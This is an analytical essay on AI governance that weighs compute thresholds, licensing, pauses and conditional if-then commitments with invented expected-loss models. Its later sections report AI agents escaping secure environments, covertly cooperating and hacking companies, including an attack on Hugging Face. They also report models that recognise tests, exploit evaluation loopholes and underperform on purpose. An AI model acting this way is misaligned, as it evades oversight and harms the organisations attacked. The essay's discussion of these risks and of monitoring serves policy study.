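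The critics have gained more evidence since then. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, which performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming tests. R1 was built on a model that uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, training that model took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's upper threshold and about 3% of the American one. Later in 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used less computation to train GPT-5 than to train the weaker GPT-4.5, though only GPT-4.5 is on the list of models above 10²⁶.

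Another problem is that thresholds based on training computation can't detect gains from computation spent after training. Muennighoff and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 worked examples and then made it reason for longer before answering. Its score on a mathematics competition rose modestly, from 50% to 57%, with no further training. The state laws do count the reinforcement learning that companies use to teach models to reason, so they partly address this problem.

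The EU's upper threshold is becoming less selective. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, which reflects the technology of 2023, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

This evidence is stronger against a fixed threshold than against using compute as a filter. Leading developers also benefit from more efficient methods, so the largest training runs each year may still produce many of the most capable models. A regulator can raise the threshold as the technology advances and add small models by name, as the EU's AI Office can. An early version of SB 53 would have required California's attorney general to report on dangerous smaller developers, but left the legislature to decide whether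 to cover them. Michigan's bill sets its threshold in dollars instead of operations. It would cover a model that cost more than $5 million in computation if the developer had spent over $100 million on models in the past year. CSIS thinks this rule may be aimed at developers like DeepSeek.

Abilities would be a more direct measure than compute. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, and the White House briefly considered mandatory review of such models before release. The White House was concerned about what Mythos could do, regardless of how much computation went into training it. But before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much computation it will use, whereas it learns the model's abilities only during or after training. An expert who fears theft or loss of control during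 training will value that early warning, while one who worries mainly about what criminals do with released models could wait for tests of the model's abilities.

A compute threshold doesn't have to be very accurate if the duty it triggers is cheap. If only one in ten of the models above the threshold poses any risk, reporting is worthwhile when that model has more than a 2% chance of causing the $10 billion harm. Licensing all ten would cost $5 billion, which is as much as it would save even if the harm were certain.

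### Can restricting access raise the risk?

Narayanan and Kapoor object to licensing for a more basic reason than its cost. In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they class licences to build or distribute powerful AI as nonproliferation, or limits on how many organisations have the technology. They expect such limits to make AI more dangerous if AI is a normal technology.

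With fewer developers, more products would depend on the same few models, and an attacker who found a flaw in one model could exploit it in every product that used it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A society that relied on keeping AI scarce would also be badly prepared if someone leaked a model or if alignment methods failed. The deep access to advanced models that safety researchers need would be limited to the licensed companies' own staff, while criminals could ignore the licensing rules.

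In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the controls would have to keep getting stricter. Nuclear nonproliferation is partly enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no such physical bottleneck, and they estimate that open models are only a few months behind the best closed ones. To keep dangerous abilities scarce, a government would have to restrict open models and perhaps paid access to closed ones. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather put the effort into protecting hospitals, schools and power grids, since those defences work wherever an attack comes from.

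That essay is a reply to the writer Derek Thompson, who argues that AI differs from earlier technologies because its abilities can surprise even its developers. He thinks this justifies giving governments the power to keep some products off the market. Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of the case for controls. They think good testing before release could give defenders time to prepare, and that nonproliferation might even be necessary if AI were going to become superintelligent.

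Supporters of licensing can also point to dangers that a single careless developer could cause. If each developer independently has a 2% chance of losing control of a model, the chance that at least one does so is about 6% with three developers and 26% with fifteen, so having fewer developers reduces this risk. But concentration increases the damage from flaws that attackers exploit, because more products share the same flaw. Which effect is larger depends on which danger an expert thinks is more likely, which may explain why people who expect uncontrollable AI are more open to restrictions.

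Licensing might also add little concentration. CSIS notes that only a handful of companies have the money, chips and expertise to compete at the frontier. If any competent developer could get a licence, the number of frontier companies might hardly change. This possibility makes large harm from concentration less likely, but it doesn't show that licensing lowers the risk, and an expert could still reasonably expect licensing to raise it.

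One such expert is enough to change the conclusion. Suppose two experts both put the chance of the $10 billion harm at 20%. The supporter thinks a licence would cut that chance to 10%, while the critic thinks it would raise it to 22%. They agree about reporting. The table gives the expected losses in millions of dollars.

| Policy | Supporter | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Reporting | 1,901 | 1,901 |
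| Licence | 1,500 | 2,700 |

The licence is not robustly better than the status quo, because the critic expects it to add $700 million to the loss. More worry about AI would only strengthen the critic's opposition, as with safety research that an expert expects to backfire, so the critic has no break-even probability. The licence is still maximal and E-admissible, because the supporter ranks it first. It would be the Γ-maximin choice if the supporter were the only expert, but with the critic on the panel that choice is reporting, whose worst expected loss is $1,901 million.

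A government could still decide to license. If it gave the critic's view less than about 42% of the weight, it would expect licensing to be better than doing nothing. But it would be taking a side on what licensing does, so it couldn't claim that the policy was justified for every expert.

A power to block individual models, like the one in the Senate draft, might attract wider support than a licence for all of them. Suppose the regulator tests every model above the threshold and delays one in fifty, and each delay costs $500 million. That averages $10 million per model, excluding the cost of the tests. If the regulator always picks the right models and so still halves the risk, the break-even probability is 0.2%, the same as for the reporting duty. If it picks models at random, it removes only a fiftieth as much risk, and the break-even probability returns to 10%. The case for a blocking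 power therefore depends on how well the tests identify dangerous models. Such a power would interfere less with competition than a universal licence, but the critic might still oppose it, because Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about governments controlling which models companies can release.

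## Does the case for a pause depend on where in the range one stands?

A pause is the most drastic of the five packages in the running example. It beats doing nothing only for experts who put the risk above 8.3%, so a panel whose credences start at 0.1% can't agree on it. But that threshold comes from invented costs and the assumption that pausing works. Actual proposals to slow AI down differ in what they would stop and for how long, and people with the same credence disagree about whether to support them.

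### What would stop, and for how long?

The shortest pauses are those a company imposes on itself. In August 2026 OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, on its newest models intended for release. *OpenAI Suspends Frontier Model Training for Two Weeks*, an article by Liu (2026) in the Chinese outlet Yicai, reports that the suspension lasted two weeks and that OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold after some of the other work resumed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the suspension to the attack by the company's agents on Hugging Face and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach OpenAI's "Critical" level of hacking ability. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company also moved resources to safety work.

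OpenAI wants its new monitoring system to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity, and estimates that the system will use about 20% as much computation as it monitors. Liu reports that some observers doubted the official explanation. A company could also cite safety to explain away a training run that had gone badly, and outsiders can hardly tell whether safety was the real reason.

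Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants all frontier developers to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) proposes three steps: each company would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Training would continue throughout. Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones of that time. He now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

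Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Karpf asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all, particularly when Anthropic is winning the race. A slowdown that every company observed could help the leader stay in front. An expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks an agreement on such a slowdown could be even harder to negotiate than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War.

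At the end of November, Amodei (2026) still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed instead that companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. In a reply from the AI Futures Project, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait, which would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four if it applied throughout the acceleration. Postponing one large training run by six weeks would gain only two or three days, because other research would continue.

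Lifland believes making the risk very small would take many years. He wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China refused, development would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the most restrictive proposal. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call for a treaty with no end date that would ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms worldwide. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, still reads them as wanting to build superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

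| Proposal | What would stop | For how long | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August halt | Reinforcement learning on its newest models | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | One company |
| Amodei's waiting period | Using a much stronger model to improve later ones | 60–90 days per model at first | A national legislature |
| Lifland's pause | AI research and development | Years, if China agrees | The United States, then China |
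| Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty | Advanced AI, its infrastructure and research on algorithms | No end date | All countries |

### Bostrom's case against waiting long

In a 2026 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, well known for his writing on existential risk, asks when superintelligence should arrive if the only aim is to benefit people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom expects a well-behaved superintelligence to cure most of what kills them. He therefore compares launching it to risky surgery for a fatal disease, rather than to Russian roulette, the usual comparison.

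The simplest version offers two choices, launching now or never launching. People alive today have on average about 40 years left. If a launch succeeds, Bostrom assumes that everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching raises life expectancy when the probability of failure, x, satisfies

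$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40$$

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If success brought only 60 years of life instead of 1,400, the cut-off would be about 33%. It would rise to 67% if those 60 years were also twice as good as life now.

On these values, every expert with a credence between 0.1% and 25% should prefer launching now to never launching, even if success adds only 20 years, so the whole panel should reject a permanent ban. Alex Turner's estimate of one in three is right at the lower cut-off, and Yudkowsky's "above 95%" could be on either side of the higher one. But hardly anyone actually has to choose between launching now and never launching, and a pause could still be worthwhile if it made a later launch safer.

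In the timing model, safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. Let p(t) be the probability of catastrophe if the launch happens after t years, m₀ the yearly death rate before a launch (1/40) and m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1400). The expected number of remaining years is then

$$E(t) = \frac{1-e^{-m_0t}}{m_0} + e^{-m_0t}\,\frac{1-p(t)}{m_1}$$

The first term counts the years people live while they wait, and the second counts the years after a launch, for those who are still alive and if it succeeds. If the risk falls continuously at a rate λ, the best time to launch is when it reaches

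$$p^* = \frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+\lambda}$$

If the risk is below p*, waiting does more harm than good. When safety work removes 10% of the risk a year, λ is about 0.105 and p* is about 18.6%. The next table lists some of the optimal delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Share of risk removed each year | Initial risk 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | At once | At once | At once | At once | At once | Never |
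| 0.1% | At once | At once | At once | At once | At once | 58.1 years |
| 1% | At once | At once | At once | At once | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | At once | At once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | At once | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | At once | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |
| 99% | 1.7 months | 5.9 months | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years | 1.1 years |

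For an initial risk of 50%, the longest delay is in the middle of the column, because only at intermediate rates of safety progress does the risk keep falling enough each year to justify waiting for a long time. With slow progress, one person in 40 dies during a year of waiting, and the risk barely falls. With very fast progress, waiting is well worth it at first, but the risk is soon so low that there is no reason to continue.

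If the risk is 20% and progress lowers it by 10% a year, the benefit and harm of delay almost balance from the start. A year's delay lowers the risk by two percentage points, but during that year about 2.5% of people die, and roughly four fifths of them would have survived the launch, a loss of about two points. The best delay is therefore only 8.1 months.

The answer therefore depends on both the credence and the rate of safety progress. If safety work removes 10% of the risk a year, an expert with a credence of 25% would wait about 2.8 years, and one with a credence of 0.1% wouldn't wait at all. If it removes only 1% a year, both would launch at once, as would anyone with a credence below 69%. With these values, Lifland's belief that safety will take many years doesn't support a pause unless the initial risk is very high.

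### Why a late pause might win more support

Bostrom expects safety work to speed up once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then test that system and use it to help them. He expects progress to slow later as the easy discoveries run out. In one of the paper's scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months after such a system appears, then 25% a year for a year, 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. The best pause once the system exists is then zero if the initial risk is 1%, 3.6 months if it is 5%, 1.3 years if it is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it is 80% or more.

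Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the technology would otherwise take ten years to arrive, with the risk falling by 5% a year in the meantime, people facing a 20% risk would do best to skip those ten years if they could and then pause for 1.3 years. So a pause in frontier training today could be a mistake even for someone who wants a pause later. But Amodei argues for slowing down now on the grounds that today's models are already an "almost endless gold mine" of lessons about safety. If he is right, some of the rapid progress that Bostrom expects at the end can be made now.

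A pause can also be justified to more experts if its benefits come early. Shortening it doesn't by itself lower the break-even probability, which stays the same if half the pause brings half the cost and half the benefit. But suppose that, in the running example, a pause costs 50 units a year and removes risk at a rate of 70% a year. The first 3.6 months cost 15 units and remove about 30% of the risk, so they break even at a credence of 5%. To be justified at the sceptic's credence of 0.1%, those months would have to cost less than 0.3 units.

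A late pause also requires someone who can stop at the right moment. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls this ability "capability restraint" and says safe development depends on it, along with safety research and the ability to measure risk. Rushing to the point where the pause would begin could destroy that ability. Bostrom himself notes that the leading developer is at most a few months ahead, so a company could pause alone only briefly without losing its place.

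### Whose interests count?

The mathematician Olle Häggström fears that politicians will take the paper literally. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström (2026) objects that it counts only the well-being of people alive today, although many of them also care about future generations. He thinks most people would not accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in return for living to 1,000, let alone 20% or 95%. He also thinks nobody should take such a gamble for humanity without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, which the paper never mentions.

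Several readers who commented on the paper made a similar objection, pointing out that people want their children to have good lives and don't want the world to end. Bostrom replied that people also want their parents to live longer, which favours an earlier launch, and that governments spend far more on living citizens than on distant generations. That is true, but as one critic answered, caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any exist.

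Bostrom also said that he wouldn't endorse this stance all things considered, but that it may be part of a more plausible view. He reached a very different conclusion in a 2003 paper. By his account, it showed that if future generations count too, even a very long delay can be best when it lowers existential risk.

Two advisers can therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about a pause. Suppose both put the risk at 20% today and expect ten years of safety work to lower it to 7%. One uses Bostrom's standard and opposes a ten-year pause, because launching now gives people alive today an average of about 1,120 more years, compared with 1,023 if they wait. The other cares mainly about whether humanity has a future. Waiting raises humanity's chance of surviving the launch from 80% to 93%, so this adviser supports the pause unless ten more years bring other dangers of a similar size.

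Age can divide people in the same way. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, someone with ten years left to live gains most from an immediate launch, while someone with 60 years left should prefer to wait about four years. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because the sick and the old have less to lose and less time to wait.

Smaller changes in values can also matter a great deal. The first row below repeats two results from the basic timing model, and each later row adds an assumption to the one above it.

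| What people care about | Risk 20%, falling 10% a year | Risk 50%, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life equally | 8.1 months | At once |
| Future years count 3% less for each year's distance | 2.6 years | 29.1 years |
| Life after a successful launch is twice as good | At once | At once |
| Each extra year adds less than the last | 1.1 years | 4.4 years |

Some commenters worried about outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. If a failed launch were as bad as a successful one is good, the cut-off in the launch-or-never model would fall from 97% to 49%. Another reader asked why the paper doesn't estimate the chance that medicine will extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that such progress would justify longer delays, but thinks it has been slow so far. In the late-pause scenario above, if the death rate had fallen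 to 1 in 1,400 a year before launch, the best pause at a 50% risk would be 6.3 years instead of 1.3.

In the economist Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year. According to Bostrom's summary, how long the planner should run it depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer.

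Some made-up numbers show why. Let g be the growth rate, δ the yearly risk of extinction, and v the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. The planner should stop when another year's growth is worth no more than another year's risk:

$$g = \delta\,v$$

With 8% growth and a 1% risk, that happens when v reaches 8. Suppose v starts at 5 and rises as people get richer, because staying alive comes to matter more to them and further growth less. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, v takes about 37 years to reach 8, and the planner accepts a 31% total risk of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, v reaches 8 in five years, at a total risk of 5%.

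Jones finds that the planner should accept much more risk if AI also lowers mortality. Extra years of life don't become less valuable as people get richer, and they are the same kind of good as the years a catastrophe would take away. This brings Jones's model closer to Bostrom's, where nearly all the benefit comes from longer lives.

In the five-package example, changing the values while keeping every probability fixed can make all the experts oppose a pause or all prefer it to doing nothing. Suppose the panel decides that the cures and growth postponed by a pause are worth 120 units. The pause package's total downside is then 170 units, and it breaks even with doing nothing at a 28% probability of catastrophe. Every expert's credence is below that, so they all oppose it. Suppose instead that they ignore the postponed benefits but count future generations, and put the loss from a catastrophe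 at 100,000 units. The break-even probability falls to 0.08%, and every expert prefers a pause to doing nothing, though the sceptic would still prefer the threshold package to a pause.

*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* (2026), posted by wolajacy, takes the first of these positions. wolajacy thinks never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk. This objection to a pause would be stronger at a lower credence in catastrophe, and might still hold at a somewhat higher one.

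Others think no calculation of expected loss can settle the question. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, argues that building something that might kill everyone is wrong in itself. A government using an expected-loss table can account for that view, or for Häggström's demand for consent, only by first ruling out the options they forbid.

### An expert who expects a pause to backfire

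So far, every expert in the running example has agreed that a pause removes 60% of the risk. We now add an expert who puts the risk at 10% under the status quo but thinks a pause would raise it to 28%. This expert accepts the usual figures for the other packages.

| Package | Worst expected loss among the original experts | New expert | Worst of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 250 | 100 | 250 |
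| Research | 225.05 | 90.05 | 225.05 |
| Threshold | 202 | 82 | 202 |
| Licensing | 195 | 90 | 195 |
| Pause | 150 | 330 | 330 |

Adding the new expert raises the pause's worst expected loss from 150 to 330, so the Γ-maximin choice moves from the pause to licensing, whose worst expected loss is 195. The expert's credence of 10% is well inside the original range. The choice changes because of the expert's belief about the effects of a pause, which is 28%, and any figure above 14.5% would be enough to change it.

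Licensing wins even though it is still no expert's first choice. The lottery between the threshold and a pause used to beat licensing for every expert, but it no longer does, because the new expert expects a loss of 144 from the lottery and only 90 from licensing.

Mixtures now make a difference to licensing too. If a government gives about 16% to 47% of the weight to the new expert and the rest to the worried expert at 25%, licensing has the lowest expected loss of the five policies, so it is E-admissible if the credal set includes mixtures. A government that takes the danger seriously but isn't sure a pause would work has a reason to choose licensing that neither expert has alone.

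The pause remains maximal and E-admissible, since experts with credences above 12% who trust it still rank it first. A government weighing the same two experts would prefer a pause to doing nothing as long as it gave the new expert less than about 30% of the weight.

### Is that expert's belief reasonable?

The most direct way for a pause to backfire is for a less careful developer to take the lead. Suppose a pause lowers the risk from 10% to 4% if nobody overtakes the companies that stop. If a reckless rival overtakes them, the risk is 40%. An expert who sees a two in three chance of this gets exactly 28%:

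$$\tfrac{1}{3}\times 4\% + \tfrac{2}{3}\times 40\% = 28\%$$

*Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker 2026), an essay sponsored by the company Mechanize, argues that only companies with a lead have the money and time to take precautions. If the leaders stopped, the companies behind would catch up, and all of them would have to take more risks. Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, which makes stopping now look premature.

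People who are much more worried than Decker share part of this objection. The writer Scott Alexander supports a global pause but opposes a campaign focused on getting companies to stop on their own and raise the alarm. Mowshowitz disagrees with him about what a one-sided stop would achieve, though he thinks their practical differences are smaller than they seem.

Irving's *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) replies that critics have attacked a weak version of the idea. In the stronger version, a company stops training more capable models and moves its researchers to safety work and products. It resumes training if its competitors don't follow, which gives them less time to get ahead. Irving concedes that this condition is harder to apply than it sounds, because the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether others were really stopping.

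The worried expert puts the risk at 25% and expects a successful pause to cut it to 10%. If the risk from a reckless rival is again 40%, this expert prefers a pause to doing nothing as long as the chance of being overtaken is below a third. If that chance were two in three, even this expert would oppose a pause, because the expected loss would be 350 with a pause and 250 without one. For the expert at 10%, the chance would have to be below 3%. A pause by one company is unlikely to meet that condition. An agreement between the United States and China might come closer, especially if it covered only the largest training runs for a limited time and let inspectors check that the biggest data centres were idle. Bostrom mentions such an arrangement.

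A second worry is stockpiled computing power. If chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, developers could make a sudden leap when it ends, and society would have had no practice with the steps in between. By contrast, wolajacy predicts that a pause would scare off the investors who pay for the chips and cause an "AI winter". But a collapse in investment would leave a smaller stockpile. A pause can hardly lead to both a dangerous leap and a long standstill, so an opponent who gives full weight to each overstates the case against a pause.

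Yudkowsky and Soares would prevent the leap by also banning the infrastructure and the research on algorithms. But a wider ban needs more surveillance, and Bostrom warns that a strong system of control could push the world towards totalitarianism. A critic of his paper replied that controls on nuclear material and on chemical and biological weapons haven't had that effect. The comparison is reassuring for large data centres, which are few and easy to spot, but less so for research on algorithms. People can do that research almost anywhere, so a government that tried to stop it would have to watch a great many of them.

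Bostrom lists other ways for a pause to go wrong. An exemption for national security could shift work to the military, where there is less oversight. A pause that came too early could make people unwilling to accept a later, more useful one. He adds that even a failed campaign for a pause might help by attracting money to safety research as a milder alternative.

Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks people worry far too much about mistakes of this sort. In her view, the harm from too much AI regulation is tiny compared with the harm from too little, and badly designed rules will mostly just slow things down. She also sees little risk that a pause would last extremely long, because people won't forget about the technology if it is so valuable. She compares opponents of a pause to someone on fire who doesn't want the flames put out, in case they can never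 get warm again.

This is a strong reply to anyone who objects only to the losses from delay. In the running example, a pause that turns out to be pointless wastes 50 units, while the worried expert expects to lose 250 if the government does nothing. But it doesn't address the added expert's objection that a pause would hold back the careful developers and leave the dangerous ones free.

Grace's comparison also depends on values. On Bostrom's figures, people alive today would each lose 1,360 years in a permanent halt, almost as much as the 1,400 they would lose in a catastrophe. Someone who cares about future generations can see a long halt as a mistake that later people could correct, unlike extinction.

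## Can a policy that waits for warning signs satisfy both ends of the range?

Sceptics oppose a pause mainly because they expect it to sacrifice a lot for no benefit. Under a conditional policy, the government would decide now what to do if a specified sign of danger appears, and would let training continue until then. This could weaken the sceptics' objection, because someone who expects no danger should also expect the government to act only rarely, provided that the sign seldom appears without danger.

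### If-then commitments

The best-known policies of this kind are if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) describes them as taking the form "if an AI model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place". If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer delays release or further development. Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

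Karnofsky's main example is about chemical and biological weapons. The "if" part, or tripwire, is that a model could give a malicious person a substantial chance, perhaps above 10%, of making and releasing a weapon that does catastrophic damage. This person has a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. Once a model can do this, the developer may release it only if determined users would reliably fail to get such help, and must store it so securely that terrorists are very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't meet both conditions shouldn't keep the model.

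Nobody can run the ideal test, in which novices would try to build real weapons. Testers can instead use harmless substitutes in a laboratory, or ask the model questions that are much easier than the real task. A model that does badly on the easy questions is probably well short of the tripwire. Since the tests are imperfect, developers can also add the safeguards when a model gets close to the tripwire, before it gets there.

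Karnofsky thinks a policy that waits for warning signs could be an attractive compromise. People who expect dangerous capabilities soon would expect it to require important safeguards soon, while people who expect them late or never would expect it to require little more than tests for those capabilities.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, and evidence about its risks arrives slowly. A government that acts early may lock in measures that don't work or even do harm, but one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. A conditional policy partly resolves this, because the government decides early and takes on most of the burden only if the evidence arrives. It still has to choose how much evidence counts as a sign. Requiring more evidence reduces false alarms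 but raises the chance of missing a real danger.

Such triggers are now common in company policies. Twelve companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes the triggers at three of them: Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" categories, and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels. All three companies promise to stop or withhold a model if the required safeguards are missing, and they name the people who decide. OpenAI's two-week halt in August 2026 followed early evidence that a model might reach its Critical level, so these triggers can affect what a company does.

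The main legal trigger is still the compute threshold, an if-then rule with a crude condition. Triggers based on a model's abilities are harder to check. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that developers' published thresholds differ substantially, and that nobody has a reliable way to confirm whether a model has crossed one.

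### Research now, and a pause only if a sign appears

We can add a conditional policy to the five invented packages. Under it, the government funds safety research now, which costs 0.05 units, and starts a pause, which costs a further 50 units, only if a warning sign appears. The sign appears in 90% of the worlds where a catastrophe would happen under the status quo, and in 5% of the others. Research plus a late pause removes 40% of the risk, compared with 60% for research plus an immediate pause.

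The probability that the sign appears is 0.9p + 0.05(1 − p), or 0.05 + 0.85p. Multiplying this by 50 gives an expected cost of 2.5 + 42.5p for the pause. In the dangerous worlds where the sign appears, 60% of the risk remains. In those where it doesn't, the government has only the research, and 90% remains. The expected loss from a catastrophe is therefore

$$1000p\,(0.9\times 0.6 + 0.1\times 0.9) = 630p$$

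Adding the cost of the research gives the total:

$$0.05 + 2.5 + 42.5p + 630p = 2.55 + 672.5p$$

The conditional policy has the lowest expected loss of the six packages when p is between about 0.011 and 0.174. Below that range research alone is best, and above it an immediate pause is best. The conditional policy also has a lower expected loss than licensing at every value of p, since both numbers in its formula are lower than those in licensing's formula, 20 + 700p.

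The threshold package no longer has the lowest expected loss for any expert, so it is no longer E-admissible. Research has a lower expected loss than the package at credences below 0.0195, and the conditional policy does at credences above 0.0043. The package remains maximal because neither alternative beats it across the whole range. An immediate pause is still the Γ-maximin choice, because at p = 0.25 its expected loss is 150, compared with about 171 for the conditional policy.

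The sceptic at p = 0.001 rejects the conditional policy because, on this expert's view, its expected loss is 3.22, compared with 1.00 for the status quo and 0.95 for research alone. The conditional policy breaks even with the status quo at a credence of 0.78%, so it isn't robustly better. The sceptic would still much prefer it to an immediate pause, which has an expected loss of 50.40.

Even the sign itself wouldn't win the sceptic over. An expert's credence after seeing it is

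$$\frac{0.9p}{0.05+0.85p}$$

In the example, the warning sign is 18 times as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one, so it raises the sceptic's credence in catastrophe from 0.1% to only 1.8%. A late pause costs 50 units and would save 300 if the world is heading for catastrophe, so it is worthwhile only if that credence is above one in six. To raise the sceptic's credence that far, the sign would have to be about 200 times as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one.

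If the sign appeared in only 0.4% of the safe worlds, it would be strong enough, and the conditional policy would be best for everyone with a credence from 0.001 to 0.18. The policy would also dominate every package except an immediate pause. Karnofsky hopes that sceptics would see such a commitment as little more of a burden than the tests, but this depends on false alarms being very rare. The next table shows how the result changes with the quality of the sign and the effect of a late pause.

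| Sign appears in dangerous worlds | Sign appears in other worlds | Risk removed by research and late pause | Expected loss | Best for p from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 40% | 2.55 + 672.5p | 0.011 to 0.174 |
| 90% | 0.4% | 40% | 0.25 + 674.8p | 0.001 to 0.181 |
| 60% | 5% | 40% | 2.55 + 747.5p | 0.016 to 0.137 |
| 30% | 5% | 40% | 2.55 + 822.5p | never |
| 99% | 30% | 40% | 15.05 + 637.5p | 0.080 to 0.147 |
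| 90% | 5% | 20% | 2.55 + 852.5p | never |

### Would anyone see the sign?

If the sign appears in only 30% of dangerous worlds, the threshold package is better than the conditional policy at every p, because 2 + 800p is always lower than 2.55 + 822.5p. With the other figures unchanged, the conditional policy is no expert's first choice unless the sign appears in at least 41% of dangerous worlds.

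Recent evidence on whether testing can detect dangerous capabilities is mixed at best. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. In some experiments, models have performed below their ability on tests. Testers can also miss a problem because they lack access or time, so a clean result does not prove that the risk is low.

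Some warning signs become visible only after harm has begun. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic got onto the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. OpenAI's agents had been communicating and collaborating before the July attack on Hugging Face, and details of this were still emerging in August. The attack was a clear warning, but a much better monitoring system would have caught the agents while they were still preparing it.

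No one can measure how often a warning sign would precede a catastrophe, because no catastrophe has happened. Experts will have to guess, and their guesses may be related to their credences. For example, someone who mainly fears deceptive AI expects the most dangerous models to be the best at hiding warning signs. If the worried expert at p = 0.25 also thinks the sign would appear in only 30% of dangerous worlds, the expected loss is 208 with the conditional policy, 202 with the threshold package and 150 with an immediate pause. The Carnegie Endowment essay concedes that the framework may never be cautious enough for people who think the risks are huge and imminent.

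A developer can catch more dangers by acting whenever it can't rule them out. Bengio and colleagues report that several did so in 2025, releasing new models with extra safeguards when tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. That was a sensible response to weak evidence because the safeguards were much less burdensome than a pause. In the table, a sign that appears in 99% of dangerous worlds and 30% of the others makes a conditional pause best only for credences between 8% and 15%. A government could require better security after a weak sign and a pause only after a strong one.

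### Could anyone still act?

Even a perfect warning sign is of little use if it comes too late. Suppose the sign is as reliable as first assumed, but research and a late pause together remove only 20% of the risk, because rivals have caught up or the dangerous model has already leaked. The conditional policy's expected loss is then 2.55 + 852.5p, and the threshold package dominates it again.

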